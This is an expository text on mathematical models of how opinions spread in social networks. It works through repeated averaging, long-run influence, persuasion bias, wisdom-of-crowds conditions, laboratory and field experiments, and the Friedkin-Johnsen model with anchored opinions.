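Two rounds of averaging are equivalent to one round with different weights. After two rounds, A's opinion is 37.5% A's starting opinion, 50% B's and 12.5% C's. A never hears from C directly, but C's 12.5% arrives through B, because A gives B a weight of one half and B gives C a weight of one quarter. If W is the influence matrix and x(t) lists the opinions after t rounds, then x(t + 1) = W x(t), so x(t) = Wᵗ x(0). By the tenth round, every row of Wᵗ is 25%, 50%, 25%, to within a tenth of a percentage point. These shares are the *long-run influence* of A, B and C, and they give the consensus: 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 35.

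You can find the shares without multiplying matrices. A person's influence is the sum, over everyone who listens to them, of the listener's influence times the weight the listener gives them. A listens to A with weight 0.5 and B listens to A with weight 0.25, so a = 0.5a + 0.25b, which means b = 2a. Likewise, b = 2c, and since the shares add up to 1, they are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The matrix leaves this row of shares unchanged, so the row is a *left eigenvector* of the matrix, with eigenvalue 1. Mossel and Tamuz point out that PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, uses the same calculation, in which a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

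When listening is mutual and people weight everyone they hear equally, including themselves, influence is simple to compute because it is proportional to the number of people each person hears, counting themselves. Under French's assumption, B would give a third of the weight to each person. A, B and C would hear two, three and two people, so their influence would be 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the consensus would be about 37.1.

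People gain influence by giving less weight to others' opinions. Raising B's weight on B's own opinion from a third to a half raises B's influence from 3/7 to 1/2. If B kept a weight of 0.9 and gave A and C 0.05 each, B's influence would be 5/6 and the group would settle on 25. If B gave A and C no weight, everyone would end up at 20.

### When opinions settle, and when they agree

Repeated averaging doesn't always converge. Suppose A ignores A's own opinion and gives B and C equal weight, while B and C both copy A. If A, B and C start at 0, 20 and 100, A moves to 60 in the first round while B and C move to 0. In the next round A moves back to 0 while B and C move to 60, and they keep swapping for ever. If C copies B instead of A, all three converge on 28.

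The two networks differ in the lengths of their loops. When B and C both copy A, every loop of listening has an even number of steps, such as from A to B and back. When C copies B, there is also a loop of three steps, from A to C to B to A. If everyone in a network can reach everyone else, opinions converge exactly when the loop lengths have no common divisor above 1. Such a network is called *aperiodic*. A person who gives some weight to their own opinion creates a loop of length 1, so one such person is enough to make opinions converge.

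Proskurnikov and Tempo give the conditions for convergence and consensus in any network. A closed group is a set of people who all hear each other, directly or through others, and hear nobody outside the set. Opinions converge from every starting point if and only if every closed group is aperiodic. They converge to a consensus if and only if there is also just one closed group. Everyone outside that group ends up with its opinion and has no influence on the result, however many they are. With two closed groups, each reaches its own consensus, and people who listen to both end up somewhere in between.

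Whether people eventually agree depends only on who listens to whom, while the size of the weights determines what they agree on and how quickly. Someone who knows only that A, B and C each give some weight to themselves and to their neighbours can predict that they will reach a consensus, but not whether it will be 25 or 45.

### How long agreement takes

The gap between A and C halves each round because 0.5 is the second-largest eigenvalue of their matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which each multiplication by the matrix scales a particular pattern of opinions. Any starting opinions of A, B and C can be written as a sum of multiples of three patterns: (1, 1, 1), where everyone agrees, with eigenvalue 1; (−1, 0, 1), where A and C are equally far from B on opposite sides, with eigenvalue 0.5; and (1, −1, 1), where A and C are together on one side and B is on the other, with eigenvalue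 0. Here the starting opinions are 35 times the first pattern, plus 50 times the second, plus 15 times the third. The first pattern never fades, and the third vanishes in one round, so B moves to 35 in the first round and stays there. After t ≥ 1 rounds, A is at 35 − 50 × 0.5ᵗ and C is at 35 + 50 × 0.5ᵗ.

In general, the pattern with the eigenvalue closest to 1 in size lasts longest. If A and C gave B a weight of 0.1 and kept 0.9 for themselves, the gap would shrink by a tenth in each round and take 44 rounds instead of 7 to fall below a dollar. The consensus would also move to 45, because A and C would each have 5/12 of the influence.

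Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain that a large network reaches agreement slowly if it contains groups that pay most of their attention to their own members, or segments that are only weakly linked. One common cause is *homophily*, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Suppose that two equally large groups each give a share h of their weight to their own members and the rest to the other group. Each round multiplies the gap between the groups' average opinions by 2h − 1, which is 0.2 when h = 0.6 and 0.9 when h = 0.95.

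The speed of convergence may matter more for a forecast than the consensus itself. If a round of averaging corresponds to a year of conversation, two groups with h = 0.95 will still have more than half their original disagreement after six years, and the facts may have changed by then. Eventual consensus is therefore compatible with the lasting camps that puzzled Abelson, if we observe the camps before they converge. But the gap between them should keep shrinking, so a gap that holds steady or widens is evidence against plain averaging.

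### Counting old information as new

There are at least three accounts of why people would average repeatedly, and each gives the weights a different meaning. In the first, people are trying to learn a fact. Suppose each person starts with an estimate equal to the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error. By Bayes' rule, they should then average the estimates they hear, weighting each in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The first round of averaging is therefore correct, but in the second round people mistakenly treat their neighbours' updated opinions as new, independent estimates.

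DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this mistake *persuasion bias*. If A, B and C are equally accurate, a Bayesian B would give each opinion a weight of one third and move to 40. A and C, knowing that B has heard everybody, would both adopt B's opinion in the next round, and no one's opinion would change after that. Under repeated averaging, A instead averages B's 35 with A's own 10, although the 35 already includes A's starting opinion and the 10 already includes B's. B's starting opinion is counted repeatedly because A and C hear each other only through B. Influence thus depends on a person's place in the network as well as on accuracy.

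Each person's weights in the example also imply beliefs about precision. B's row makes sense if B is twice as precise as A or C, but A's row only if A and B are equally precise. If B really is twice as precise, the best possible estimate is 35, which the group reaches by luck. DeMarzo and colleagues proved that a naive group of fixed size makes the best use of its information only if the weights meet a knife-edge condition of this sort.

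Their other main result is that when people discuss many issues, their remaining differences on all of them eventually line up along one axis. Suppose A, B and C also discuss a second question, on which they start at 60, 90 and 30. After one round they are at 75, 67.5 and 60, and after two at 71.25, 67.5 and 63.75. B started highest but is now between A and C, as on the first question. The same would happen on practically any question, because only the slowest-fading pattern of differences is left, and that pattern depends on the network rather than the question. Reaching this point takes more rounds in a larger network. DeMarzo and colleagues offer this result as an explanation of the left-right spectrum in politics.

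The model explains why views on gun control and tax line up without assuming an ideology that links them. But in the model, views become more aligned only as the disagreement shrinks. To get camps that are both aligned and far apart, a modeller has to add something that stops the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement from disappearing, such as people's attachment to their starting positions.

According to *An Experiment on Network Density* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann found in 2017 that people neglect the correlation between sources even in simple settings where the link is mechanical. An experiment by Corazzini and others tested the model more directly. Four people in a network each received a number, had to estimate the average of all four, and could tell their neighbours any number they liked. Their final estimates showed double counting. People can avoid this by passing on who originally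 said what. Mobius, Phan and Szeidl ran a field experiment to compare such tagging with naive averaging, and tagging fitted the results better. Talk among friends often includes the source ("Ben says his doctor told him"), unlike a number on a screen.

### Wanting to agree

Averaging also describes people who aren't trying to learn anything and just want to be close to their friends. Suppose B chooses a position x to minimise the weighted sum of squared distances from the neighbours' last positions and B's own, which is 0.25(x − 0)² + 0.5(x − 20)² + 0.25(x − 100)². Setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted average, 35. Golub and Jackson note that the model covers this case, in which each person makes the best response to what others did last time. Their 2012 paper, *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, treats learning and matching friends side by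 side and reaches the same result about homophily and speed for both.

If A wants to be near B and B moves, A has a reason to move again, regardless of which opinions went into B's new position, so repeated averaging is not a mistake here. The weights measure how much A minds differing from B.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the discomfort of differing grows with the square of the distance, and no one has strong grounds for it. If discomfort grew in proportion to distance instead, the best response would be the weighted median, and B, who puts half the weight on 20, would stay at 20. The account also assumes that people look only at the last round, but A and C could see that everyone is converging and jump straight to the final value. People who only want to match others would be as happy to agree on 90 as on 35. That may be true of which side of the road to drive on, but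 it is an odd assumption about a tax. The next model in this line of work lets people care about their own view as well.

The line-judging experiments are some evidence that people want to agree, but participants chose between fixed answers, so the results can't distinguish averaging from taking the median.

### Respect as a reason to average

The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner defended averaging as rational in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981). They consider a group that has shared all its evidence and arguments and still disagrees. Each member gives every member, including themselves, a weight for their competence on the question. If B gives A and C some weight but sticks to 20, B is acting as if they deserved a weight of zero, which contradicts B's own assessment. So B must move to the average. The same argument applies to the new opinions,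 and repeated averaging ends in consensus if a chain of respect links the members.

One objection is that respect gives a reason to move once, not repeatedly. Once B has taken account of A and C, their later positions contain nothing that B hasn't already counted. Lehrer and Wagner reply that later rounds use a different kind of respect. One can respect C as a judge of climate damage and B as a judge of who judges climate damage well. A doesn't know C's work but trusts B's assessment of people. A gives B a weight of 0.5, and B gives C a weight of 0.25, so A has a reason to give C 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. This is the weight that C's starting opinion has in A's opinion after two rounds. In Lehrer and Wagner's general version, the weights can differ between levels.

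This answers the double-counting objection, but it requires people to judge who is good at judging the judges of judges, and hardly anyone has a settled view about that. If people just reuse their first weights at every level, as in the simple model, they assume that skill at a task goes with skill at spotting it in others.

Another objection is to the step from "B doesn't move" to "B gives the others no weight", which works only if averaging is already the right way to respond to people one respects. It isn't when people hold separate pieces of evidence, as Ada and Ben did about the coin, but Lehrer and Wagner's argument is only for people who have already shared their evidence. It is less clear how respect should affect their opinions after that. Bradley (2007), in *Taking Advantage of Difference in Opinion*, observes that opinions can differ because people have different information or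 different skill in judging it, and that either difference gives people a chance to improve their own opinions. Once they share their information, only the difference in skill remains. But Carla's prior of 0.9 may come from neither, and Ada can think Carla competent without seeing why she should adopt part of Carla's prior.

Another objection to averaging probabilities is that the result can depend on whether people average before or after seeing the evidence. Before any flips, Ada gave the coin a 0.5 chance of favouring heads and Carla gave it 0.9. If they average first, they get 0.7, and three flips with one head and two tails then lower this to 0.5. If they look at the flips first, they get 0.3 and 0.79, which average to 0.55. The order stops mattering if they instead multiply their odds together and take the square root. Odds of 1 and 9 then combine to 3, which the flips turn into 9/7,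 a probability of 0.56, and looking at the flips first also gives 9/7. Gilardoni and Clayton, in *On Reaching a Consensus*, proved that repeating this method, called logarithmic pooling, leads to consensus under essentially the same conditions as ordinary averaging. The argument for consensus therefore still holds, though the number people agree on changes.

Robert Laddaga raised a related difficulty. Suppose Ada and Ben agree that two events are independent, but Ada gives each a probability of 0.2 and Ben gives each 0.8. Averaging gives each event 0.5 and both together 0.34. Independence would require 0.25, so the pooled view treats the events as linked although neither Ada nor Ben does. Lehrer and Wagner replied that a good method need not preserve agreement about independence. Their position seems reasonable in this example, because if the first event happens, that suggests Ben was the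 better judge, and the group should then think the second more likely.

A group that accepts the argument still has to choose the weights. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether groups should weight members by expertise or equally. Martini and Sprenger examine this choice in cases such as biologists who differ over the size of an endangered population. Weighting the wrong person more heavily can do more harm than weighting the right person more heavily does good. If one person typically misses by 10 and another by 20, the best weights of 4/5 and 1/5 reduce the typical error to about 9, while equal weights give about 11. Giving the 4/5 to the wrong person raises it to about 16, compared with 10 for the better person alone.

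### When a crowd finds the truth

The consensus need not be correct under any of the three accounts. Golub and Jackson studied large groups of naive averagers who each start with the truth plus an independent error with mean zero. They call a society wise if its consensus converges to the truth as its population grows, and they proved that this happens if and only if the long-run influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

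The consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, so it contains each person's error in proportion to their influence. If A, B and C each typically miss by 10 dollars, their plain mean typically misses by 5.8 and their consensus by 6.1, so B's extra influence adds little error. In a crowd of a million where one person has half the influence, that person's error alone would typically put the consensus off by 5 dollars, however accurate the other 999,999 were.

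One person can have half the influence on a group's final opinion even if everyone else gives them little weight. Suppose everybody else gives 10% of their weight to one celebrity and keeps 90% for their own opinion, while the celebrity gives 10% to all the others combined. The celebrity then has half the influence, whatever the size of the crowd. Cutting both figures from 10% to 1% doesn't change this, because influence here depends only on the ratio between the weight each person gives the celebrity and the total weight the celebrity gives the others.

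A person can have most of the influence even if few people listen to them directly. In another of Golub and Jackson's networks, people stand in a long line, and each gives 80% of their weight to the person in front and 20% to the person behind. The person at the head gives the 80% to themselves. Only one other person listens to the head directly, but the head has about 75% of the influence, however long the line is. A survey that counted each person's listeners would not reveal this.

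Golub and Jackson show that a network guarantees wisdom if no small group gets far more attention than it gives and no small group ignores nearly all of society. If listening is mutual and people weight their neighbours equally, it is enough that each person's share of all the links shrinks to zero as the network grows. Mossel and Tamuz have a sharper result for yes-or-no questions. For a group of a given size, the consensus is most likely to fall on the right side when everybody has equal influence.

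How quickly a society reaches agreement does not determine whether it is wise. If everyone copies one person, they agree at once but may well be wrong. If everyone puts 99.9% of their weight on their own opinion and spreads the rest evenly, they reach the truth, but extremely slowly.

The theorem also requires everyone to start with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops this requirement and lets people without an opinion adopt one from those who have one. The weight of each starting opinion is then roughly proportional to the size of the part of the network closest to it, and a society that would otherwise be wise may end up using only a fraction of what its members knew. Averaging cannot remove an error that all members share, whatever the network.

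### When there is no truth to find

Now suppose that A, B and C agree on every fact about a tax but want it set at 0, 20 and 100 respectively. With the same matrix, the consensus is still 35, and Mossel and Tamuz's proof that a consensus exists holds for any starting numbers. When the numbers were estimates of a harm, 35 was too low because the best estimate was the plain mean, 40. For preferences, 40 is just another possible compromise, so 35 is no longer too low. If the three had voted, the median, 20, would have beaten any other tax.

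The calculation does show whose view prevails, which was French's original question. Changing B's starting opinion by 10 dollars would change the group's final opinion by 5 dollars, while the same change to A or C would move it by 2.50, so a campaigner who could reach only one of them should choose B. Here the condition for wise crowds becomes the condition that no individual keeps a noticeable share of power as the society grows. Whether that is desirable is a political question, and the matrix doesn't determine the answer.

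*A Survey on Nonstrategic Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Grabisch and Rusinowska, 2020) reserves the term "non-Bayesian" for models of this kind, and gives ethical issues and the size of a budget as example topics. Readers who see a claim that a network "aggregates opinions efficiently" should check whether the writer thinks there is a true answer to find.

### Averaging against Bayes in experiments

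Nearly all the direct tests concern facts, because Bayes' rule then gives a prediction to compare with people's guesses. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran the same game with 665 people in 19 Indian villages and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. The experimenters picked one of two bags at random, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with the colours reversed. Seven players each saw a ball from the bag, so each had a 5/7 chance of a correct hint. They then guessed the bag, saw the guesses of their neighbours in a network, and guessed again, for six rounds on average. Everyone had a map of the network. In India a correct guess in a randomly chosen round paid 100 rupees. Together with a 20-rupee participation fee, this was just under a day's wage.

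Players could pass on only a colour, so averaging here means following the majority among one's own last guess and the neighbours' last guesses. Chandrasekhar and colleagues chose networks in which players who do this would behave differently from Bayesians. In one kind of situation, a player hears only people whom one neighbour also hears, as A does with B. If all the players are Bayesian, that player should copy the better-informed neighbour. In another kind, a player has already worked out which colour most of the seven saw, and should never change their guess again. The table gives the shares of cases in which players departed from Bayes' rule.

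| Situation | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Group stays with a wrong guess when Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Player doesn't copy a neighbour who hears everything the player hears | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Player knows the majority of the hints but later changes anyway, as averaging predicts | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Player reacts to a neighbour who can't have learned anything new | 93.1% | 61.4% |

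Failing to copy the better-informed neighbour is weak evidence against Bayesian learning, since a Bayesian who doubts that neighbour's reasoning need not copy them. The last two rows give stronger evidence, because a Bayesian would never do these things, no matter what the others were like. Some of these results rest on few cases, with only 35 for the students who knew the majority.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the mixture of the two types that best explained all the guesses, allowing for slips, which both populations made about 13% of the time. The best-fitting share of Bayesians was 10% among the villagers and 50% among the students. The standard error for the students is 18 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a share anywhere from about 15% to 85%. The two groups differed in country, year and setting as well as education, so the difference in shares may not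 be due to education.

When people exchange only a yes or a no, a lasting share of them can get stuck on the wrong answer, a possibility that the theorem about wise crowds leaves out. If three friends who all know each other and have two outside contacts each start with the wrong colour, each sees three votes out of five for it, counting their own, and they will never change, no matter what the rest of the world has found out. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call such a group a clan, meaning that every member has at least as many links inside it as outside. When people can exchange exact numbers, small changes still get through and a large network can learn the truth. In simulations of yes-or-no exchange on the real networks of 75 Indian villages, with hints that were right 60% of the time, about 20 to 25% of people got stuck on the wrong answer on average, and over 45% in the worst village.

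Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, found evidence against both naive averaging and Bayes' rule. Their participants also got an imperfect hint and guessed repeatedly, but Grimm and Mengel varied how much people knew about the network. This knowledge should not affect naive averagers, who use only their neighbours' guesses, yet it changed the share of correct guesses. Naive averaging still fitted more of the individual decisions than Bayes' rule did, but each model correctly predicted the belief a group settled on only about 25 to 30% of the time. Grimm and Mengel conclude that people discount information from neighbours who have been listening to the same sources, but more crudely than a Bayesian would.

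Agranov, Gillen and Persitz also could not match their laboratory data with either model, even after adding random errors or extra weight on a person's own view. But Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Choi, Gale and Kariv in which people in networks of only three behaved consistently with Bayes' rule, perhaps because it is still possible to keep track of who knows what in a group that small.

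A rule that correctly predicts most individual decisions can still forecast the wrong final outcome, because small errors build up over the rounds and a few careful people in central positions can change the result. In all these games, the players had a hint, a payment for being right, and no other stake in the colour of the bag. In a disagreement about taxes, by contrast, C may listen to B for many rounds and still want 100.

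## Adding attachment to one's own position

Plain averaging cannot describe that C, because it eventually moves everyone in a connected network to the same number. In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen changed the rule so that people keep returning to a position of their own. Each person has an *anchor*, a fixed position that pulls them back however much others say, and a *susceptibility*, a weight between 0 and 1 that they give to others rather than to the anchor. In each round,

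new opinion = susceptibility × weighted average of current opinions + (1 − susceptibility) × anchor.

The weights in the average come from the influence matrix, so the average usually includes the person's own current opinion. At a susceptibility of 1 the rule is plain averaging, and at 0 the person never changes their opinion. Friedkin and Johnsen take the anchor to be the person's opinion before the discussion. Proskurnikov and Tempo explain that outside conditions shaped these starting opinions, which therefore bring the group's history into the discussion.

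### Where A, B and C end up

Suppose A, B and C want a tax of 0, 20 and 100 dollars, use the same weights as before, and each have a susceptibility of 0.5. In the first round B's weighted average is 35, so B moves to the midpoint between 35 and B's anchor of 20, which is 27.5.

| Round | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 27.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 68.8 |
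| 3 | 8.9 | 27.5 | 76.1 | 67.2 |
| Limit | 9.2 | 27.5 | 75.8 | 66.7 |

We can find the limit directly by solving for the opinions a, b and c that the rule leaves unchanged. A gives a weight of 0.25 to A's own current opinion, 0.25 to B's and 0.5 to the anchor, so a = 0.25a + 0.25b + 0.5 × 0, which simplifies to a = b/3. In the same way, c = b/3 + 200/3. B's opinion b is two thirds of 20 plus one third of the midpoint between a and c. Substituting the expressions for a and c gives b = 27.5, from which a and c follow.

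Disagreement persists because agreement is no longer an equilibrium. If all three held the same opinion, averaging would leave it unchanged, but each person would then move back towards their own anchor. They could stay in agreement only if their anchors were identical. This is true whoever listens to whom, so adding links to the network doesn't change it.

With the susceptibilities on the diagonal of Λ and the anchors in u, opinions settle at (I − ΛW)⁻¹(I − Λ)u. The inverse equals I + ΛW + (ΛW)² + …, which adds up influence along chains of one person, two people and so on, and discounts each chain by the susceptibility of everyone it passes through. A's final opinion is 71% A's own anchor and 25% B's. C's anchor reaches A only through B, so it makes up 4%. Each person ends with a different mixture of anchors, whereas under plain averaging all three ended with the same mixture of starting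 opinions.

The inverse exists unless some group of people, all with a susceptibility of 1, listen only to members of that group. This follows from the matrix results in Proskurnikov and Tempo's tutorial. Anchors also stop opinions from swapping back and forth forever. If A averages the opinions of B and C while they copy A, a susceptibility of 0.9 for all three shrinks the swings by a tenth each round.

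Every final opinion is a weighted average of anchors, so nobody can end up more extreme than the most extreme anchor. The rule can preserve existing divisions, but it can't push a moderate population to opposite extremes.

### How much the susceptibility matters

| Susceptibility of all three | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 23 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
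| 0.5 | 9.2 | 27.5 | 75.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.8 | 21.3 | 32 | 54.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.95 | 31.0 | 34.3 | 40.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 0 |

People who give four fifths of the weight to others still keep a third of their initial disagreement, because their initial opinions count in every round. When everyone has the same susceptibility λ, a pattern of disagreement that plain averaging would multiply by μ each round ends at (1 − λ)/(1 − λμ) of its starting size. The gap between A and C has μ = 0.5, which gives the last column.

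The same formula shows the effect of a segregated network. If the two groups from before each give a share h of their weight to their own members and susceptibility is 0.8, they keep 24% of their original gap when h = 0.6 and 71% when h = 0.95. At a susceptibility of 1, the gap disappears in both cases. Opolot (2019), in *Prejudice, group cohesion and the dynamics of disagreement*, also concludes, more generally, that cohesive groups reinforce the effect of attachment but cannot sustain disagreement without it.

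Attached people also settle sooner, since each round multiplies the remaining movement by λμ instead of μ. Opolot concludes that when a campaign targets a strongly attached population, opinions stop moving early, and further persuasion is wasted unless it changes the anchors.

*Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model* (Pironti, 2018) shows that when everyone's attachment is tiny, the group comes close to consensus, but generally not at the value plain averaging gives. That value depends on how strong each person's attachment is relative to everyone else's. If A and C put 0.1% of their weight on their anchors and B puts 1%, all three end up near 23, whereas plain averaging gives 35. If only B has an anchor, everyone ends at 20, however weak B's attachment is. A forecaster who knows only that a group is "very open-minded" can therefore predict near-agreement, but not the value the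 group will settle near.

### Staying true to oneself or agreeing with others

Repeated averaging can describe people who want their opinions to be close to their friends', and adding an anchor means they also want to stay close to their own position. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren's *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012) models each person as minimising the squared distance from their own anchor plus the weighted squared distances from their neighbours' opinions. The opinion that minimises this sum is the one the Friedkin and Johnsen rule prescribes. Repeated updating therefore leads to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can lower their own sum by changing their opinion alone.

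The equilibrium usually isn't the best outcome for the group, because each person ignores the discomfort that their position causes others. Suppose three people in a line have anchors 0, 1/2 and 1, and each gives equal weight to their anchor and to each neighbour. In equilibrium the outer two move to 1/4 and 3/4, and the group's total discomfort is 3/8. If they moved to 1/3 and 2/3, the total would fall to 1/3, but neither would choose to go that far.

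Bindel and colleagues proved that this example is the worst possible when influence is mutual. The total cost in equilibrium is then at most 9/8 of the minimum, even if people differ in how much they care about their own view.

The limit no longer holds when influence runs one way. Suppose 1,000 people with an anchor of 0 listen to a celebrity whose anchor is 1 and who listens to nobody. Each follower settles at 1/2 and has a cost of 1/2, for a total of 500. If the celebrity moved to 0, the followers would be at 0 too, and the total cost would be 1. If the celebrity instead starts listening to a single follower, the celebrity settles at 2/3, the followers settle at 1/3, and the total falls from 500 to about 222.

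These figures, including the small bound, measure discomfort rather than error and depend on the assumption that discomfort grows with the square of the distance. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Compromise in Opinion Formation* reports a considerably higher ratio for a cost function designed to represent compromise.

### Why someone who wants the truth might keep an anchor

Banerjee and Compte (2023), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, found a reason for people who care only about being right to anchor on their initial opinion. Such an anchor seems useless because a Bayesian's current belief already includes their first evidence, so going back to it counts that evidence again.

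In their model, everyone starts with an estimate equal to the truth plus an error. They then hear other people's estimates with another error, which stays the same throughout the conversation. For example, someone might always think their friends are a little more alarmed than they are. Each person chooses how much weight to keep on their initial estimate, and how fast to adjust, to end up as close to the truth as possible on average, given what everyone else chooses.

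If nobody mishears, people choose no anchor, and the group reaches the consensus that makes the best use of its information. Any persistent mishearing makes plain averaging disastrous. Suppose Ada and Ben both start at 0 and move halfway towards each other in every round, but Ada always hears Ben's number as 1 higher than it is. After one round Ada is at 0.5 and Ben at 0, and after two they are at 0.75 and 0.25. Their average rises by 0.25 in each round without limit, reaching 10 after forty rounds, because Ada keeps overestimating Ben's number and Ben keeps moving towards Ada.

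A small anchor ends this. If each gives a tenth of the weight to their own starting number and the rest to what they hear from the other, Ada stops at 4.7 and Ben at 4.3. If they divide the weight equally, they stop at 0.67 and 0.33. But a heavy anchor also wastes what the other person knows, so the best weight is a compromise. Banerjee and Compte's equation for two equally accurate people gives these values:

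| Typical mishearing, relative to the typical error in a starting estimate | Weight each person chooses for their own start | Share of the starting gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 3% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 36% |

The last column excludes the direct effect of mishearing. In the 1% case, the anchors create about six times as much disagreement as the mishearing does directly. This illustrates Banerjee and Compte's main point about disagreement, which is that when errors are small, most of it comes from people's reasonable defence against those errors. Still, 3% of the original gap is small. For the account to explain camps that stay far apart, people would have to misunderstand one another badly even though they all want the truth.

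The weight people choose individually is also lower than what is best for the group. Someone who sticks more closely to their own estimate passes on information that others don't have, but isn't rewarded for it. In the 1% case, the best common weight is about 0.13, more than twice what each person chooses.

Banerjee and Compte then consider two large groups that have little contact with each other, where members of each group hear one another only through a central person. If members' weight on their own estimates is already below the best level, halving it halves the typical disagreement within each group and doubles the typical gap between the groups' averages. The gap grows because members' own estimates do less to counter the central person's errors, so each group's shared opinion drifts further. Attachment to one's own view therefore preserves disagreement within groups while limiting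 the distance between them, the opposite of what one might expect from stubbornness.

The argument assumes that people settle on one rule for many problems and improve it through experience. The case for an anchor is stronger when errors lean in one direction, for example when people mostly pass on messages that suit their politics. People don't need an anchor if they hear each other correctly and are unsure only about how accurate everyone's first estimate was.

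### Experiments with groups of four

*Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo for the claim that the Friedkin and Johnsen model is the only one tested in a sustained series of experiments on how people's opinions change. Friedkin and Bullo are both associated with the model, so the experiments deserve scrutiny.

The largest data set comes from Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*. They randomly assigned undergraduates at a university on the American West Coast to 30 groups of four. Each group discussed 15 dilemmas in random order, under either high or low pressure to agree. Each dilemma had no correct answer and offered a choice between a risky option with a high payoff and a safer one with a lower payoff. Participants stated how confident they would have to be, from 0 to 100%, to take the risk.

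Students first recorded their answers privately. They talked until opinions settled, typically for 11 minutes, and recorded their answers again. Each student then divided 100 units of influence among the four group members, including themselves, to show how much each person had shaped their final answer. These numbers give the influence matrix. The share a student kept also sets their attachment, so someone who kept 40 units has a susceptibility of 0.6. With the private starting answers as anchors, the model then predicts all the final answers without any fitted parameters.

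Across 1,800 answers, predicted and actual final opinions had a correlation of 0.87. That correlation could be high simply because people don't move much, so the correlation of 0.81 between predicted and actual *changes* of opinion is more informative. There was also plenty of disagreement within groups, with the highest and lowest starting answers typically 50 points apart. When Friedkin and colleagues added starting opinions to the regression, the coefficients implied that students had moved about 16% further than predicted, so the model somewhat overstated their attachment to their starting opinions.

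The weakness is that students reported who had influenced them after the discussion, when they knew how far they had moved and towards whom. A student who had gone from 30 to 70 would probably give a lot of units to the person who had said 70 from the start. The weights may therefore already reflect the changes the model was meant to predict. The check also compares the model with starting opinions, but not with plain averaging or the guess that everyone ends up at the group's mean. The evidence would be stronger if weights from one set of dilemmas predicted changes on another.

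The same data suggest that attachment changes over time. Students whose starting opinions had carried more weight in earlier discussions gave their own opinions more weight in the next one. An extra 10 percentage points of past influence went with about 5 extra points of self-weight after the first dilemma, rising to about 17 after the fourteenth. In simulations of this process, one member usually becomes completely closed to influence while the others become completely open, so the group adopts that member's starting opinion. A model of a committee that meets every week should probably let susceptibility change between meetings.

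### When one issue depends on another

The model so far treats each issue separately. *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints* (Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2016) adds a second table, the logic matrix C, whose rows show how much a person's belief in one statement depends on their beliefs in others. In each round, people average what they hear about every statement, recombine the results according to the logic matrix, and then mix in their anchors. If X lists everyone's certainty about every statement, the rule is X(t + 1) = ΛW X(t)Cᵀ + (I − Λ)X(0).

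Their example is American opinion before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The three statements are that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, that these weapons were a real and present danger, and that a preemptive invasion would be a just war. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, gave a speech at the United Nations that tied the second and third statements to the first. In the simulation, people start out nearly sure of the first statement, undecided about the second and nearly sure that the third is false. If they treat the statements as unrelated and have no anchors, they reach a separate consensus on each and reject the war. If they accept Powell's logic, they come to believe all three. Proof that the weapons didn't exist would then lead them to reject all three.

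Attachment to initial opinions weakens the effect that belief in one statement has on belief in the next. Suppose everyone is 95% certain of the weapons and starts 10% certain that an invasion would be just. With a susceptibility of 0.5 and Powell's logic, they end up 52.5% certain that it would be just, instead of the 95% they would reach without attachment. People who never change their minds can remove the effect altogether. In one simulation, a faction that stays 10% certain of all three statements pulls everyone else down to 10%.

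In the most striking case, only three of six policy-makers think that the weapons would justify a war. At the start all six are at most 16% certain that an invasion would be just. Nobody has an anchor, and five of them give 80% of their weight to the sixth, who accepts the link. With these numbers all six end up about 94% certain of all three statements. The three who reject the link still come to believe that an invasion would be just, because they trust someone who accepts the link.

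Linked issues also help explain how views on different issues can line up while people still disagree. Persuasion bias left this open because, under plain averaging, views line up only as disagreement fades. A shared logic can produce ideological camps as well as agreement. If anchors keep people divided on a central statement, and everyone accepts that the other statements follow from it, the population splits the same way on all of them and stays split.

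The Iraq model is only an illustration, though. Friedkin and colleagues chose the starting certainties instead of estimating them from polls. They report that a slight majority of Americans supported an invasion before 2003, which is hard to reconcile with a simulated public that begins nearly certain that an invasion would be unjust. Polls showed support surging after the invasion began, but other influences, such as loyalty to troops in combat, could have had the same effect. The model also treats "a just war" as a statement that is true or false, like the existence of a stockpile. It can represent someone who accepts every factual claim in Powell's speech but opposes the war on principle only by giving that person a different logic matrix.

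### Does the anchor assume what it should explain?

If A, B and C had the same anchor, they would agree. The Friedkin and Johnsen rule therefore produces lasting disagreement only if people start out disagreeing, and it doesn't explain why they do. Abelson wanted to know what one must assume to get lasting division, and assuming that people start divided and stay attached to their positions can sound like restating his question.

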